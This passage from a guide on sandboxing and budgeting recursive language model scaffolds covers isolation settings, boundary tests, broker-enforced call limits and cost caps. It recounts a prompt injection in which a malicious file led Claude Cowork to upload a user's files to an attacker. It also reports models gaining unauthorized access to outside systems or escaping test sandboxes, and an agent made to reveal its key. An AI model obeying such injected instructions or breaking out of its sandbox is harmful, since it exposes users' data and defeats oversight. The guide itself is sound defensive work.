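DSPy starts out safer because it runs the code in Pyodide under Deno, with no access to files or the network, and creates a new interpreter for each run. DSPy wasn't among the seven products that Tokarev and Pearl tested, but their findings suggest that the protection comes more from Deno's permissions than from Pyodide. Developers can accidentally weaken this protection by passing in extra tools for the code to call. For example, a tool that fetches web pages lets the code reach the network even if the interpreter blocks direct access. DSPy still marks its RLM as experimental and lists sandbox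 lifetime among the unsettled parts.

Hugging Face's *REPL Environment for OpenEnv* also has a sensible design. Its standard client connects to a remote server, and developers must choose a separate class, `LocalREPLEnv`, to run code in the same process.

### The settings, in order

Code that is strongly isolated from the kernel can still send a document to a stranger over an open network connection. The settings inside the sandbox therefore matter as much as the kind of sandbox, and network access is the first setting to address.

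RLM code doesn't need internet access because the corpus is already in the REPL and sub-calls go through the broker. The egress rule can therefore block every connection except the one to the broker. NVIDIA also advises restricting DNS, the service that turns names into network addresses, because code can send data out in the names it looks up. Red Hat (2026) notes that Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, can't filter traffic by domain name without additional software.

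Letting model-written code contact the model provider directly can expose a user's files, as an attack on Claude Cowork showed. Cowork's sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's API because the product needs it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account through the API, whose address was on the approved list. Anthropic now assumes that approving an address gives code access to every function there, and its proxy rejects requests that don't carry the sandbox's own token.

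The team should mount the corpus read-only and include only the documents that this user may see and this question needs. Code that needs temporary files can have a small scratch folder. The `context` variable in the REPL remains writable, but later checks can compare it with the read-only copy. Anthropic warns about symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. Software must find where a link points before checking whether that location is permitted, or a link inside an approved folder can lead outside it.

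Secrets should never enter the sandbox, because code can't leak a key it doesn't have. The broker holds the key for the model provider. The team should also turn off the access token that Kubernetes, if used, places in each workload by default. If the code must use another service, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the key to each request, as in the prototypes described in *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026). The proxy keeps the key hidden, but the code can still do anything the key allows, so the key should have narrow permissions.

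Limits on memory, processor time and disk space keep one bad loop from disabling the machine. The corpus in the pageant example has roughly 33 million characters, assuming four per token. Python stores each character in one to four bytes, so the text takes between 33 and 133 megabytes. A two-gigabyte limit would leave room for more than a dozen copies. The team should also cap the number of processes and the time each turn may take.

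Each run needs a fresh sandbox. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* warns that a sandbox shared between users can carry private data, or something a malicious document left behind, from one session to the next. Varda and colleagues observe that slow start-up makes reuse tempting. A pool of running but unused sandboxes is as fast as reuse, without this risk. DSPy lets developers reuse an interpreter, but only for sequential calls to the same RLM instance within a single trust boundary.

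At depth 2 and above, every child that writes code should have its own sandbox. Otherwise, a child that reads a hostile document could change the variables its parent relies on. Daytona's *Build deep Recursive Language Models* describes a run on a large code repository that created 40 children, 25 directly under the root model and 15 below those, and finished in 316 seconds. Each child had its own sandbox, which the software deleted when the child finished. A default limit of 50 sandboxes applied to the whole run. Each child also received a full copy of the repository, but when documents are confidential, a child should get only the part it has to read.

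Isolation also hides the code from the team's own monitoring. Companies evaluating Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's solution was to export event logs, which falls short of live monitoring. Before launch, the team should decide which logs to export from the sandbox and who will read them.

### NVIDIA's mandatory and recommended controls

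NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory and recommends six more. It wrote the list for coding agents on developers' computers, so some items must be adapted for recursive scaffolds.

| Grade | NVIDIA's control | In a recursive scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Block network access except to known-good locations | Allow only the broker |
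| Mandatory | Block writes outside the workspace | Allow one scratch folder |
| Mandatory | Block writes to all configuration files | Keep prompts and settings outside the sandbox |
| Recommended | Block reads outside the workspace | Mount only this run's documents |
| Recommended | Sandbox the whole development tool and everything it starts | Include helper programs and any tools the code can call |
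| Recommended | Separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Use a micro virtual machine or Kata |
| Recommended | Ask the user every time an action would break a rule | Refuse the action and log it |
| Recommended | Inject secrets so that the agent never sees them | Keep keys in the broker or a proxy |
| Recommended | Manage the sandbox's lifetime | Create one per run, then delete it |

Blocking reads and protecting secrets should be mandatory for a scaffold that works on confidential documents. Asking the user for permission is a poor fit because nobody watches most runs, and it has limits even when someone is watching. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention as requests piled up.

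### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published by georgebuilds in March 2026, compares sandboxes on seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over destructive actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4, a scale explained in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. At 0 there is no enforcement, and at 1 the code can ignore the rule. At 2, software enforces a rule that the code can't bypass from inside but an operator could change. At 3, the kernel enforces the rule irreversibly. At 4, the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

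A product that is strong in some layers can still leave a gap in another. E2B scores 4 for compute isolation, resource limits and files, but 2 for the network and only 1 for credentials, because it supplies secrets as environment variables that the code can read. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2, so E2B doesn't meet that requirement on its own. A team can avoid this problem by never giving the sandbox a secret.

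The taxonomy's seven layers are a useful checklist, but its scores are a weak basis for choosing a product. The taxonomy is a first version that awaits community review, and nearly all the scores come from product documentation rather than testing, according to TechRadar's article, whose author runs a company called Coder. When a team combines two products, the taxonomy takes the higher score for each layer, which assumes that the stronger control covers every route. For example, a proxy that hides a key does not protect it if somebody also left the key in an environment variable.

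### When the network setting is wrong

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to run without internet access, and the prompts told the models they had none, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended.

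The open connection went unnoticed for months. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't begin its search until July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three of the four incidents. The fourth turned up in August in transcripts the first search had missed. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed anything either.

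The models in these tests were instructed to attack a target and ran without the usual safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about how a model would behave on a task such as summarizing contracts. The configuration error, however, is relevant to any sandbox. Telling a model in the prompt that it has no network access doesn't remove that access, and a diagram of a sealed environment doesn't prove that the running one is sealed. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense. It now asks partners that run such tests to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

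### Tests for each boundary

A team can check most boundaries with a few lines of Python. The code should run in the REPL, by the same route as the model's code, because a test from an administrator's terminal may run with different permissions. Here, the two names in capitals stand for the name and numeric address of a server that the team controls:

```python
import os, socket

def refused(action):
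    try:
        action()
    except OSError:
        return True
    return False

print(refused(lambda: socket.create_connection((SERVER_IP, 443), timeout=3)))
print(refused(lambda: socket.getaddrinfo(SERVER_NAME, 443)))
print(refused(lambda: open("/corpus/test.txt", "a")))
print("MODEL_API_KEY" not in os.environ)
```

All four lines should print `True`, but the first also prints `True` if the server is down, and the third if the folder `/corpus` doesn't exist. The team should therefore run the script once in a deliberately open sandbox, with network access, a writable corpus and a dummy key, and confirm that every line prints `False`. Similarly, Marchand and colleagues ran a known solution to each task to make sure that an escape was possible.

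The other boundaries need slightly longer tests:

| Boundary | Test | Result if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Host files | Put a file with a unique phrase on the host and search for it from the sandbox | No match |
| Other users' data | Put a unique phrase in a second user's documents and search for it | No match |
| Memory | Create a variable larger than the limit | The sandbox stops and other runs continue |
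| Disk | Write more than the limit to the scratch folder | The write fails and the host's disk is unaffected |
| Time | Run an endless loop | The turn ends at its time limit |
| Fresh sandbox | Leave a file and a variable behind, then start a new run | Neither exists |
| Separate children | Have a child overwrite a variable that its parent uses | The parent's value stays the same |

At depth 2, the team should repeat the file, network and secret tests inside a child. A setup mistake could leave a child's code running on the host, in the default `local` environment, while the root model's code runs in a cloud sandbox.

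Scripts find only the gaps someone thought to look for. A team can supplement its own checks with ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe*, a tool for testing AI sandboxes, and with a capable model. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model review the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, stopping to report if it succeeds. People should supervise the attempt closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access and preferably sit inside a second sandbox. Marchand and colleagues used this nested design for their benchmark and put the target file in the outer layer, so that reading it proved an escape. While they were building the benchmark, models found four ways out that the researchers hadn't planned.

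The short script is quick enough to run at the start of every session, and the corpus should not load if it fails. The team should run the longer tests before the first release and after any change to the sandbox, the library or the host. It should also repeat the supervised escape attempt when it switches to a stronger root model, since the new model may find weaknesses in the sandbox that the old one could not.

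## Limiting depth, turns and sub-calls

A well-configured sandbox still has one open connection, to the broker, and isolation doesn't limit how many requests code sends over it. A team therefore needs limits on how deep a run can go, how many turns each REPL can take and how many sub-calls the whole run can make. The limit on total sub-calls matters most, and two of the three libraries compared below don't have one.

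### The worst case

Let $T$ be the number of turns each REPL may take, $m$ the number of sub-calls its code makes in each turn, and $D$ the maximum depth, which is at least 1. The root model runs once per turn, $T$ times in all, and its code makes $Tm$ sub-calls over the run. When $D = 1$, the sub-calls are all plain model calls, so the total is $T + Tm$, or 330 calls with 30 turns and 10 sub-calls per turn.

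At depth 2, each of the 300 sub-calls can open its own REPL. These 300 children take up to 30 turns each, which adds 9,000 model calls. The code in each child makes 300 plain calls, which adds another 90,000. The total is 99,030. In general there are $(Tm)^i$ REPLs at level $i$, counting the root as level 0, and each needs $T$ model calls. Below the last REPLs come $(Tm)^D$ plain calls:

$$N = T\sum_{i=0}^{D-1}(Tm)^i + (Tm)^D$$

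The simpler formula earlier counted every sub-call once. This one gives a higher total because a sub-call with its own REPL calls the model on every turn. It still leaves out the extra request that some scaffolds make when a REPL runs out of turns, which could add as many as 301 more calls at depth 2.

At ten seconds per call, 99,030 sequential calls would take more than eleven days. A real run is unlikely to use its full allowance at every level, but the limits should still cover that case.

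The formula also assumes that $m$ stays at 10, but usually nothing enforces this, because the model decides how many sub-calls to make in each turn. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab point out that the context window itself limits the number of turns, since a root model that adds $c$ tokens per turn to a window of $K$ tokens gets at most $K/c$ turns. For GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and 2,500 tokens per turn, that is 108 turns. This limit doesn't cap the sub-calls within each turn, and it disappears if the scaffold summarizes old turns to free up space, which their library offers as an option.

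A depth limit is therefore not much of a limit on its own. At depth 1, a single turn containing an endless loop of sub-calls never reaches the turn limit, because the turn never ends. A single counter for the whole tree of calls closes this gap. Suppose the root model keeps its 30 turns and everything below it, including the turns that children take, shares an allowance of 300 model calls:

| Limits in force | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
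|---|---|---|---|
| 30 turns per REPL, any number of sub-calls | No maximum | No maximum | No maximum |
| 30 turns per REPL, 10 sub-calls per turn | 330 | 99,030 | 29,709,030 |
| 30 root turns, 300 other calls shared by the tree | 330 | 330 | 330 |

Keeping the root model's turns out of the shared allowance lets the model take another turn and write an answer from what it has, even if a loop uses up all 300 calls.

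With a shared counter, one child can use up the allowance before its siblings start. A team can give each child a smaller allowance within the total. Turn and depth limits remain useful, since a child that re-reads one variable for 30 turns wastes time without making any sub-calls.

### Two runs that did too much

The runs that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab published include two examples of excess, both with Qwen3-Coder. One is the run over 3,182 questions mentioned earlier, which began with a function that made one sub-call per line. After testing several versions, the model ran a loop over the first 1,000 questions in batches of 30. If a batch raised an error, the code classified its questions one at a time. The loop needs 34 sub-calls if no batch fails, and the fallback would add 1,000 more if every batch failed. That step of the run made 382 sub-calls, and the final answer was correct. The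 whole run cost only $0.38, but Zhang, Kraska and Khattab think far fewer sub-calls would have been enough.

The other is the run described earlier that rebuilt a finished list of user pairs five times and then returned a wrong answer. On the first pass, the code labeled 787 questions in batches of 100, which took eight sub-calls and 77 seconds, and then built the list in a few milliseconds. The model tried to return the list, but the run continued for ten more steps of checking and rebuilding until the scaffold asked for a final answer. The run cost $1.12. A cap of 20 sub-calls would have allowed the first pass and one complete repeat, then blocked any further sub-calls.

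Failed attempts to finish may be a common cause of extra turns. In Qwen3-Coder runs collected to train a smaller model, 16% of turns misused the marker for a written answer and 13% misused the marker for returning a variable. If many runs hit the turn limit, a team should check for rejected answers before raising the limit.

In the warning they added to Qwen3-Coder's prompt, the researchers described sub-calls as expensive and told the model to put around 200,000 characters in each. An OOLONG text has about 131,000 tokens, or roughly half a million characters, so three sub-calls would have been enough to follow that advice, but the model averaged about 500. Some of these were probably worthwhile, since a model may label five lines more reliably than a thousand. The rest of the prompt also worked against the warning by encouraging the model to use sub-calls "as much as possible".

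The warning is only guidance, because the scaffold runs the model's loop even if the loop goes against the advice, whereas a limit is code that refuses the 301st call in every case. The effect of a warning also depends on the model. GPT-5 needed none, so a prompt that works for one root model may be wrong for its replacement. The warning is still worth keeping, because a model that batches well gets more done within the same limit.

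### The broker, step by step

The limit has to sit where model-written code can't change it, so the broker keeps the counter and the limits outside the sandbox, along with the provider's key. It handles each sub-call as follows:

1. **The request leaves the sandbox.** The `llm_query` function inside the REPL does very little. It packages the prompt with a token, a random string that the broker issued for this REPL, and sends both over the one permitted connection.
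2. **The broker identifies the REPL.** It looks up the token to find which run the request belongs to and how deep the REPL is. It should ignore any depth or run number in the request itself, since code in the sandbox could write anything there.
3. **It checks the size.** A request with too many prompts, or with a prompt too long for the model, goes no further.
4. **It checks the depth.** If the request asks for a child with its own REPL and the run is already at its maximum, the broker refuses or makes a plain call instead.
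5. **It counts.** The broker checks the shared allowance and deducts from it in a single step.
6. **It forwards the prompt.** Only now does the broker add the provider's key. It also picks the model, or checks the requested one against a short list.
7. **It returns the reply** and records the REPL, the prompt's size, the model and the outcome.

The list of permitted models in step 6 is easy to forget. In OpenEnv, an open-source framework for environments in which models act and train, `llm_query` accepts an optional model name, according to Hugging Face. Without a check on that name, code could send a thousand trivial prompts to the most expensive model the API key can access.

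In outline, the broker looks like this:

```python
def take(run, n):                     # the only place that counts
    with run.lock:
        if run.used + n > run.limit:
            return False
        run.used += n
        return True

def handle(request):
    repl = repls.get(request.token)
    if repl is None:
        return refuse("unknown token")

    sizes = [len(p) for p in request.prompts]
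    if not 1 <= len(sizes) <= MAX_BATCH or max(sizes) > MAX_CHARS:
        return refuse("wrong size")

    if request.wants_repl:
        if repl.depth + 1 >= repl.run.max_depth:
            return refuse("depth limit reached")
        return [run_child(repl, p) for p in request.prompts]

    if not take(repl.run, len(sizes)):
        return refuse("call limit reached")
    return [send_to_model(p) for p in request.prompts]
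```

The root REPL has depth 0. `run_child` gives each child a new sandbox, a new token and a depth one higher than its parent's, but the same `run` record. It calls `take(run, 1)` before each of the child's turns. It should also refuse to open more than a set number of children, since each one occupies a sandbox even before its first model call.

Code in the sandbox can read its own token, but this does little harm. The token works only through the broker and only for this run, so malicious code can at most use up the run's own allowance.

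Existing libraries provide some of this path. For containers, the library described in *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* runs a small proxy on the host that passes model calls in and out. Hugging Face's server version of OpenEnv routes recursive calls through its own broker. A team starting from either mainly has to add the token, the checks and the counter.

### Where counting goes wrong

The simplest way to miscount sub-calls is to add one each time code uses the batch function, so that a batch of 3,182 prompts uses only one unit. DSPy avoids this by counting every prompt in a batch separately.

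A limit on batch size also needs a rule for batches that exceed it. The source code for Meta's OpenEnv includes an optional limit on children per batch. If a batch exceeds it, the software drops the extra prompts and returns a shorter list without an error. Code that pairs questions with answers using Python's `zip` would then silently omit the unanswered questions from the result. Refusing the whole batch is safer because it shows the root model that it has to split the work differently.

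**Retries** can multiply the bill without changing the sub-call count, because many client libraries repeat failed requests automatically. With two retries each, 300 sub-calls can become 900 requests to the provider, some of which may cost money even though no reply arrived. `send_to_model` should call `take` again before each new attempt, and the team should turn off automatic retries in the client library. Retries in code the model writes, such as Qwen3-Coder's fallback from batches to single questions, already pass through the broker as new sub-calls.

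**Parallel calls** can exceed a limit if checking the counter and adding to it are separate steps. For example, if a run has used 299 of its 300 calls and eight workers check the counter at the same moment, all eight may proceed, bringing the total to 307. The lock in `take` prevents this by letting only one worker check and add at a time. OpenEnv locks its count of children in the same way.

**Counters that restart for each sub-agent** are the most harmful, because they let calls multiply across levels, which a shared counter should prevent. fast_rlm, another RLM library, lets each sub-agent make 20 model calls by default. If every call could start another sub-agent, three levels would allow 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 calls. fast_rlm also limits spending and tokens, and its token limits count usage across all sub-agents, so the per-agent limit isn't its only protection.

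DSPy's counter covers one run and resets when the next begins. This works as long as each run contains only one RLM. The built-in sub-calls are plain LLM calls, but a developer could add recursion with a custom tool that starts a second RLM, and each inner RLM would then get its own allowance of 20 turns and 50 sub-calls. The outer limit covers only `llm_query` and its batched version, so a loop that used the tool 100 times could cause 7,000 model calls while the outer counter stayed at zero. A web service that restarts failed runs has a milder form of the same problem, because each restart resets the counter. It can avoid this by applying the limits to each user question instead of each run.

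### What the libraries limit by default

The table lists the settings for the RLM library, DSPy and OpenEnv. "Off" means the setting exists but has no value until a developer supplies one.

| Limit | RLM library | DSPy | OpenEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | `max_depth`, 1 | No setting; sub-calls are plain | `max_depth`, 1 |
| Turns per REPL | `max_iterations`, 30 | `max_iters`, 20 | `max_iterations`; examples use 30 |
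| Plain sub-calls per run | None documented | `max_llm_calls`, 50 | None |
| Child REPLs per run | None documented | Not applicable | `max_children_total`, off |
| Children per batch | None documented | Not applicable | `max_children_per_batch`, off |
| Time per child | No separate setting | Not applicable | `per_child_timeout_s`, off |
| Parallel calls in a batch | `max_concurrent_subcalls` for child RLMs | 8 | `max_batch_workers`, 8 |

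Only DSPy limits the number of plain sub-calls. With its defaults, a run makes at most 20 root turns, 50 sub-calls and one final extraction, or 71 model calls, not counting retries. When code exceeds the sub-call limit, DSPy raises an error and passes it back to the root model, which can finish the job in ordinary Python.

OpenEnv has the most settings, but they limit less than a developer might expect from their names. `max_children_total` counts only children that get their own REPL, across every level of the tree. At the default depth of 1 there are no such children, because the software turns each recursive request into a plain call before it reaches the counter. Setting `max_children_total` to 50 therefore has no effect at that depth. At depth 2 it does limit the number of child REPLs, but each can still make any number of plain calls. The software also checks the time limit per child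 only between turns, so a slow model call or a long loop of calls inside one turn continues past the deadline.

Hugging Face's examples for OpenEnv use 30 turns and a depth of 2, the same values that gave a worst case of 99,030 calls in the calculation above. The settings are harmless in one example, where the task is to find the number in "The answer is 42", but a service that reuses them risks that worst case.

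The libraries also differ in what a depth number means. From depth 1 upwards, the RLM library and OpenEnv agree with Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, so a maximum of 2 allows one level of child REPLs below the root. A maximum of 0 can mean different things. In the research it means no sub-calls, but OpenEnv's recursive function falls back to a plain call at any setting below 2, including 0. To prevent sub-calls in OpenEnv, a team has to remove the functions that make them. OpenEnv's logs can also be misread, because the root REPL is numbered 0 and its children 1. A run with a maximum depth of 2 therefore never records a REPL deeper than 1.

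The RLM library's documentation is inconsistent on recursion depth. According to its client page, only a maximum depth of 1 works, and deeper recursion is not yet implemented. *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, which covers the June 2026 release, describes recursive calls that open child RLMs. The newer page is more likely to be right, but a team that relies on either behavior should test its installed version.

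### Choosing values from pilot runs

Default limits are a reasonable starting point, but they need adjusting because the right number of sub-calls depends on how much text a model has to read. According to DSPy, one sub-call can handle about 500,000 characters, so fifty can read at most 25 million. The corpus in the pageant example has about 33 million characters, so a question that required a model to read all of it would need at least 66 sub-calls.

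For work of that kind, a team can calculate the minimum number of sub-calls from the number of items and the batch size. Labeling 3,182 questions in batches of 100 takes 32 sub-calls. A cap of 74 would allow two full passes and ten calls for checks, but not one call per line. Daytona's demonstration of DSPy, which tracks the wealth of five characters through the 117 chapters of *The Count of Monte Cristo*, raises the turn limit to 40 and sets its own limit on sub-calls. At one sub-call per chapter, the default limit of 50 sub-calls would have run out before the middle of the novel.

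When the amount of reading is hard to predict, the team should use a pilot to set the limits. In the pilot, it runs realistic questions, including some on its largest corpora, under generous but enforced limits. For each run, it records the number of turns, sub-calls and child REPLs, and whether the answer was right. If successful runs reach a pilot limit, the team should raise that limit and repeat them, because they might have used more without it.

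The largest count among the successful pilot runs is a better basis for the limit than the average, since a few runs are usually far longer than the rest. If later questions resemble those in the pilot, the next successful run has at most a $1/(n+1)$ chance of exceeding the maximum of $n$ earlier ones, or about 2% after 50 successful runs. Setting the limit at one and a half times that maximum leaves some margin. If the margin makes the worst case too expensive, the team has to accept losing some good answers.

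How many correct runs a cap stops depends on the model and the task. In the original experiments, Qwen3-8B tended to make more sub-calls on runs it got wrong, so a tight cap would mostly have stopped failures. But Qwen3-Coder averaged 500 sub-calls on its correct OOLONG runs, and a cap of 50 would have stopped many of them. GPT-5, which used sub-calls sparingly elsewhere, made more of them on BrowseComp+ than any other model. A team should therefore look at right and wrong answers separately, set limits by question type if the types differ much, and repeat the pilot when it changes the root model.

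Turn limits need less tuning. The defaults of 20 and 30 are enough for many tasks, and a run that hits the limit often has a problem that more turns wouldn't solve.

### A test with a runaway program

The limits need a test that tries to break them. To make it free, the team replaces both models with stubs, small programs that return fixed text. The stub for the root model always returns the code below, and the stub for sub-calls returns "OK" and counts the requests it receives. With the limit set to 100, the code tries to make 10,000 sub-calls:

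```python
for i in range(10_000):
    try:
        llm_query("Reply with OK.")
    except Exception:
        pass
```

The second stub should receive exactly 100 requests. If it receives more, some calls are bypassing the counter. If it receives fewer, the broker is probably counting something twice, or another limit stopped the run first. The team should rely on the stub's count, because a broker that miscounts will also report the wrong total.

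The test uses a `try` block because models write such code themselves. Qwen3-Coder's batch loop caught every error and carried on with single questions. Returning an error stops such a loop only if the broker keeps refusing calls, so the test has to continue well past the first refusal. The broker can also end the run after, say, 1,000 refusals, so a loop can't occupy it indefinitely.

The same two stubs, with different code, can test the other limits:

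| Runaway program | Result if the limit holds |
|---|---|
| One batch of 10,000 prompts | The broker refuses it with an error; the code never receives a shortened list |
| Eight parallel sub-calls with one call left | The stub receives one more request |
| Every sub-call fails | The stub receives 100 requests, including retries |
| Every REPL opens two children | REPLs appear only down to the maximum depth, and the whole tree stays within 100 calls |
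| The root model never gives a final answer | The run stops at its turn limit, with at most one further request for an answer |
| A child assigns a new value to every counter it can find | The stub's count doesn't change |

The test with two children also shows how a library counts depth. With a maximum of 2, the log should contain the root REPL and one level of children. If a second level of children appears, the library counts differently from Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, and the team should lower the setting by one.

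These tests take seconds, so they can run automatically whenever the team changes the scaffold or updates a library. Updates are a real risk, since DSPy lists call budgeting among the parts of its RLM that are still changing and advises developers to pin a version. Daytona's demonstration sets the turn limit through `max_iterations`, which DSPy now calls `max_iters`. DSPy's current constructor would reject the old name with an error, but a library that accepts unknown settings would ignore it and silently use the default.

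## Capping money, tokens and time

A run of 300 calls can cost a few cents or a thousand dollars. In the $0.38 Qwen3-Coder run described earlier, the 382 sub-calls in one step averaged at most a tenth of a cent each. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, with no attacker involved. The charges came to about $50,000, or roughly $3.30 per call. A limit of 300 calls would have stopped the loop at about $1,000.

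Calls differ this much because providers charge by the token, at rates that depend on the model. A sub-call that labels one line and a sub-call that reads 500,000 characters each add one to the counter. The root model's turns also get more expensive as a run goes on, because each turn sends the whole history again. If a run starts with a prompt of $P$ tokens and each turn adds $c$ tokens, then $T$ turns process

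$$TP + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,c$$

input tokens in total. With 30 turns and 2,500 tokens per turn, the second term is about 1.09 million tokens, although the turns produced only 75,000 new ones. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, use this formula for agents that call outside tools, and it applies equally to a root model. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill usually grows more slowly than the token count.

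### What runs have cost

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab published the mean cost of each setting with its standard deviation. For GPT-5 on OOLONG, the figures were:

| Setting | Mean cost per run | Standard deviation | Costliest run, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | $0.14 | $0.02 | $0.14 |
| Depth 0 | $0.37 | $0.42 | $0.80 |
| Depth 1 | $0.43 | $0.85 | $2 |
| Depth 2 | $1.10 | $3.25 | $10 |
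| Depth 3 | $0.51 | $0.54 | $1 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. If costs have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest is at least $(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)/\mu$, which the table rounds down. So at least one run at depth 2 cost nine times the average or more. OOLONG has 50 questions, and one run of about $24 plus 49 of about 64 cents each would produce the same mean and standard deviation. A single expensive run might explain why depth 2 looks twice as expensive as depth 3.

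Expensive outliers also raise the average cost of RLM runs above that of direct calls, although the median run cost less. If the most expensive runs on a team's own questions are also those that struggle to find an answer, a money cap will mostly stop runs that would have failed anyway.

These prices are for 2025 models, so the amounts will be different today. The long tail is more likely to persist, because it comes from runs that keep going and has little to do with token prices.

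### Reserving money before each call

The simplest money cap checks, before each call, whether the run has spent less than its limit. This fails when calls run in parallel, because a call's cost isn't known until it returns. Suppose a run has spent just under its $3 cap, and its code sends eight calls at once that could cost up to $0.40 each. All eight pass the check, and the run can overshoot by up to $3.20, which more than doubles the bill. Requiring at least $0.40 to be left doesn't solve the problem, because all eight calls still pass when exactly $0.40 is left, and the run can then overshoot by up to $2.80.

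Reserve-and-settle accounting prevents this. It works like the hold a hotel places on a credit card. Before each call, the broker works out the most the call could cost and sets that amount aside. If too little money remains, it refuses the call. When the reply arrives, the broker records the true cost and releases the rest.

The broker can calculate the most a call could cost from the length of the prompt and the longest reply it allows. At $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a prompt of 160,000 tokens costs $0.20 and a reply of up to 20,000 tokens costs up to $0.20 more, so the broker reserves $0.40. If the reply has only 1,000 tokens, the call costs $0.21 and the broker releases the remaining $0.19.

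```python
def reserve(run, prompt, model):
    worst = (count_tokens(prompt) * model.input_price
             + model.max_output * model.output_price)
    with run.lock:
        if run.spent + run.reserved + worst > run.cap:
            return None                  # refuse the call
        run.reserved += worst
    return worst

def settle(run, worst, usage):
    cost = price(usage) if usage is not None else worst
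    with run.lock:
        run.reserved -= worst
        run.spent += cost
```

The last function also covers calls whose outcome is unknown, such as when the connection drops. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, sensibly releases the reservation if the call certainly never started, and charges the maximum if the call may have run and no better measurement exists. It also charges each process's usage to every process above it. A scaffold needs this at depth 2, where a child's spending has to count against the whole run.

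In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested parallel agents that shared a budget. Without a lock, they overspent in 30 of 30 trials, while three versions with proper accounting, including a locked Python counter, never did. Khan also built a Rust library that rejects code that copies or reuses a budget. On single-agent tasks, a four-line Python counter did just as well, so a team with a Python broker has little reason to switch languages. Overruns are common enough to plan for, as Khan found 63 confirmed cases across 21 agent frameworks. These cases come from public bug reports, so they can't be used to estimate how often overruns happen.

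Reserving each call's maximum cost ties up money that most calls never use. Khan's default method, which estimates tokens from the prompt's length in bytes, reserved about six times the true cost on average. Getting an exact count from the provider's tokenizer brought the reservation close to the true cost, but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds per call. With a $3 cap, only seven reservations of $0.40 fit at once, even if each call costs only a cent. The broker should therefore let an eighth call wait for another to settle, and refuse it only if waiting couldn't free enough money. Limiting reply length also helps, since a sub-call that returns one label doesn't need room for 20,000 tokens.

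As with the call allowance, the broker should reserve enough of the budget for one or two root turns, so that sub-calls can't use up what the root model needs to write its answer.

### Caps per run, per user and per day

A service that handles 1,000 runs a day at a mean cost of $0.43, the figure for GPT-5 on OOLONG at depth 1, spends about $430 a day. A cap of $3 per run, about three standard deviations above the mean, would still permit $3,000 a day, seven times the expected bill, and more if the number of runs increases. If a bug made every run loop, the service could spend that much without any run exceeding the cap.

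A daily cap can be much tighter, because cheap and expensive runs average out. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total is $0.85 × √1000, or about $27. Ordinary days should then stay between about $350 and $510, and a cap of $600 would rarely be reached unless traffic grew.

A single user could exhaust the daily cap with 200 runs at $3 each and lock everyone else out. A cap of $30 per user per day still allows about 70 average runs, and 20 users would have to reach their caps before the service stopped. Companies already use such caps for their staff. Uber, for example, limits employees to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs*.

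| Cap | What it limits | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Per run, $3 | One runaway loop | Many runs that each stay just under the cap |
| Per user and day, $30 | One user or one stolen login | A fault that affects everyone |
| Per day, $600 | The whole service | Spending that bypasses the broker |
| At the provider | Everything charged to the key | Depends on how quickly the provider enforces it |

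The broker has to check the first three caps in one step, or a call could reserve money under one cap and then fail at the next. If several brokers share the load, they need a shared record of the daily total. The daily cap should cover a rolling 24 hours, because with a reset at midnight, a fault that starts at 11 p.m. can spend two days' budget in two hours.

Stopping runs halfway because the daily cap has run out wastes the money already spent on them. The broker can instead reserve the full $3 from the daily cap when a run starts and release the unused part when it ends. Every run that starts can then use its full budget, but fewer can run at once. With $430 already spent, the remaining $170 would cover 56 simultaneous runs.

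### Attacks on the budget

Spending that bypasses the broker usually means a stolen key. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an attacker who supplied keys to a service that resells access to AI models. In under eight hours, the attacker made more than 500,000 calls and ran up a bill of nearly a million dollars for the victim. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that someone found an exposed agent dashboard at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and got the agent to reveal its key. The thief used the key for about three weeks, and METR valued the credits at about $600,000. A cap inside the scaffold could not have limited the spending in either case.

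The provider's spending limit is the last defense, so a team should find out exactly what it does. Tom's Hardware describes a Google Cloud customer with a budget of $7 and a spending cap of $1,400 who woke up to a bill of $18,000 after an attacker sent 60,000 requests with a forgotten public key. Some limits only send alerts, and others act on figures that lag behind actual spending. Prepaid credit is a firmer limit if automatic top-ups are off. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* describes a software executive who left them on during a weekend of coding and discovered at dinner that an agent had used $1,000, the amount of each refill.

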